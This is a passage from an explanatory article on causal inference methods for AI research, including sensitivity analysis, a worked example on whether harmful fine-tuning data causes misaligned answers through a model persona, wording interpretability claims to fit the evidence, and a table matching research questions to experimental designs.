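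This approach has two limits. If the true graph isn't among the candidates, the estimates for each wrong graph can still look precise. And if every candidate omits the same confounder, all the estimates can be biased. In one of Okubo's simulations, an unmeasured confounder raised the estimate under the otherwise correct graph by 0.20, with no visible sign of the bias.

### How much error would overturn the result

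Sensitivity analysis asks how bad a problem would have to be to change the conclusion. For noise in a suspected confounder Z, the partial correlation formula gives a quick answer. Random error multiplies the product r_xz r_yz by the reliability of Z. If an association remains after adjustment, a perfect measurement of Z would have removed it if the reliability is

r_xz r_yz / r_xy

The average correlation between similarity and judges' scores is 0.84. If accuracy correlated at 0.85 with similarity and 0.90 with the score (invented numbers), the partial correlation controlling for accuracy would be 0.33, close to the lowest that Goel and colleagues found. The formula gives (0.85 × 0.90)/0.84 = 0.91, so even an accuracy measure with a reliability of 0.91 could leave a partial correlation this large when similarity has no effect. This is only a rough guide for their study, because similarity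 and accuracy are calculated from the same answers and may share errors.

A similar calculation works for an unmeasured cause U. If U is equally correlated with X and Y after adjustment for Z, it would need a correlation with each of

√|r_xy.z|

to explain the whole remaining association. That is 0.59 for a partial correlation of 0.35, and 0.81 for one of 0.65. For the rank correlation of −0.148 between diversity and shared errors, it is only 0.38, with opposite signs for the two variables. To judge whether such a cause is plausible, researchers can compare these figures with the correlations of covariates they did measure.

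### Six steps, applied to the persona example

Suppose the analyst downloaded the 40 fine-tuned models, so other people chose the training data. As in the first invented table, harmful data (X) correlate at 0.72 with misaligned answers (Y) and at 0.90 with the persona reading after training (M). M correlates at 0.80 with Y, so the partial correlation of X and Y given M is zero.

1. Name the effect. A developer who is deciding whether to use the harmful data needs their total effect on misaligned answers.

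2. Put the variables in order of time. The starting model's persona comes first, followed by the choice of data, the training, the later persona reading and the answers. Only the starting persona could have influenced the choice of data.

3. Draw the rival graphs. In graph A, developers with toxic starting models chose harmful data, which had no effect of their own. In graph B, harmful data shift the persona, and the persona worsens the answers. In graph C, harmful data worsen the answers by another route, and the unrecorded number of training steps affects both the persona and the answers. Controlling for the starting persona is necessary under A and harmless under B and C, so the analyst should do that and leave out the later reading.

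4. Report the estimates with and without each covariate. With variables scaled to variance 1, the unadjusted slope is 0.72, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.49 to 0.95. Controlling for the later reading gives a slope of 0, but the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.46. Even if this slope measured the direct effect, a direct effect more than half as large as the unadjusted slope would still be possible. The analyst should measure the starting models and report that adjusted estimate as the main result.

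5. Test sensitivity to noise and unmeasured causes. If the later persona reading has a reliability of 0.9, correcting for the error changes the partial correlation from 0 to −0.47. This is awkward for graph B, because a noisy measurement of a complete mediator should leave some positive association, not zero. It could be chance, or it could be a sign of graph C. For C to explain the whole association between persona and answers among models with the same data, the number of steps would need a correlation of about 0.71 with each.

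6. Choose an intervention on which the graphs disagree. If the analyst randomly assigns the data to copies of one base model, A predicts no difference in the answers, while B and C predict one. Changing the persona while keeping the data the same then separates B, where the answers change, from C, where they don't.

The developer needs only the first of these experiments. The easiest step before running either is to ask whoever trained the models how many training steps they used.

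Experiments can also settle disputes between causal graphs in other fields. Okubo compared regression estimates of a job training program's effect on earnings with the result of a randomized trial, which found a gain of $1,794 a year. Among regressions with the same demographic controls, those that left out 1975 earnings gave an average loss of about $900, while those that included them gave an average gain of about $1,000, which is within the trial's margin of error. This is strong evidence against the graph in which earlier earnings don't affect who joins the program, though it doesn't prove that any of the other graphs is correct.

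### Wording a claim to fit its evidence

The last choice is how to describe the result. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals into three levels taken from Pearl: associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention.

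If activations at some layer predict refusals, researchers can call refusal "decodable" from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim a causal effect on the prompts they tested. Neither result shows that they have found the only mechanism behind refusal, since other parts of the network might produce the same behavior.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 claims, 53.5 percent used language that could suggest a higher level than the method supports. Most of these were one level too high, such as claims that described the result of activation patching as "the circuit" for a task. A smaller group, 12.4 percent of all claims, used a word like "encodes" or "represents" when the method showed only an association.

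These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications, and when seven language models classified the same claims, their agreement was moderate (0.56 for the wording and 0.66 for the method, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that they can read the information out. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that were too strong only because of such conventional wording, the share fell to 47 percent. They warn against taking either figure as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

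Their scheme is too lenient about the word "mediates", which it puts on the second level, with evidence from interventions. Steering is an intervention, but it tests only the step from the persona to the answers, so it can't by itself show that the persona mediates the effect of harmful data. A claim about the share of that effect the persona mediates belongs on the third level, because it rests on cross-world averages.

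For the 40 downloaded models, the analyst could write that "harmful data did not predict misalignment among models with similar persona readings". The analyst would need the randomized experiment to write that "harmful data had no effect".

### Matching questions to designs

Two recent papers add designs for questions that the persona example doesn't cover. One question is whether a property of a dataset makes it harder to learn from. Researchers could keep only the datasets that happen to have the property, but these may come disproportionately from certain sources. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) compares this selection with an intervention that gives the property to datasets from every source. The sources are simple random text generators, so the researchers know exactly how each dataset was produced.

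Usage logs can mislead researchers about which of two models serves users better, because a user's unrecorded needs may affect both which model they choose and how satisfied they are. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) shows that researchers can solve this problem by combining a randomized experiment with simulated outputs from each model for the same request. The logs then only make the estimate more precise. The method assumes that the model's output depends on nothing about the user except the request, and that the choice of model affects satisfaction only through the output.

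| Question | Design | Covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Does this training data change behavior? | Randomly assign the data to copies of the same base model | Only ones from before training, for precision |
| Did the data change behavior in models that other people trained? | Compare models with similar starting points, under several candidate graphs | Starting persona and capability, measured on separate questions |
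| Would the data still do harm if the persona stayed at a chosen level? | Randomize the data and hold the persona at that level in every copy | None from after training, unless needed to correct a known confounder |
| How much of a prompt's effect passes through one component? | Patch the component in both directions and report the interaction | None |
| Does a written test statement change the answer? | Insert a statement or a neutral sentence at the same place | None |
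| Does a judge favor similar models beyond the quality of their answers? | Compare answers to the same question that are equally correct according to an answer key | Verified correctness of each answer |
| Which group of models will make fewer shared errors? | Choose groups on one set of prompts and test them on other questions | Capability, measured on questions not used for the outcome |
| Does a property of the data make it harder to learn? | Give the property to datasets from every source | None, if the sources stay the same |
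| Which model serves users better? | Randomize which model users get, and simulate both models' outputs | The user's request |
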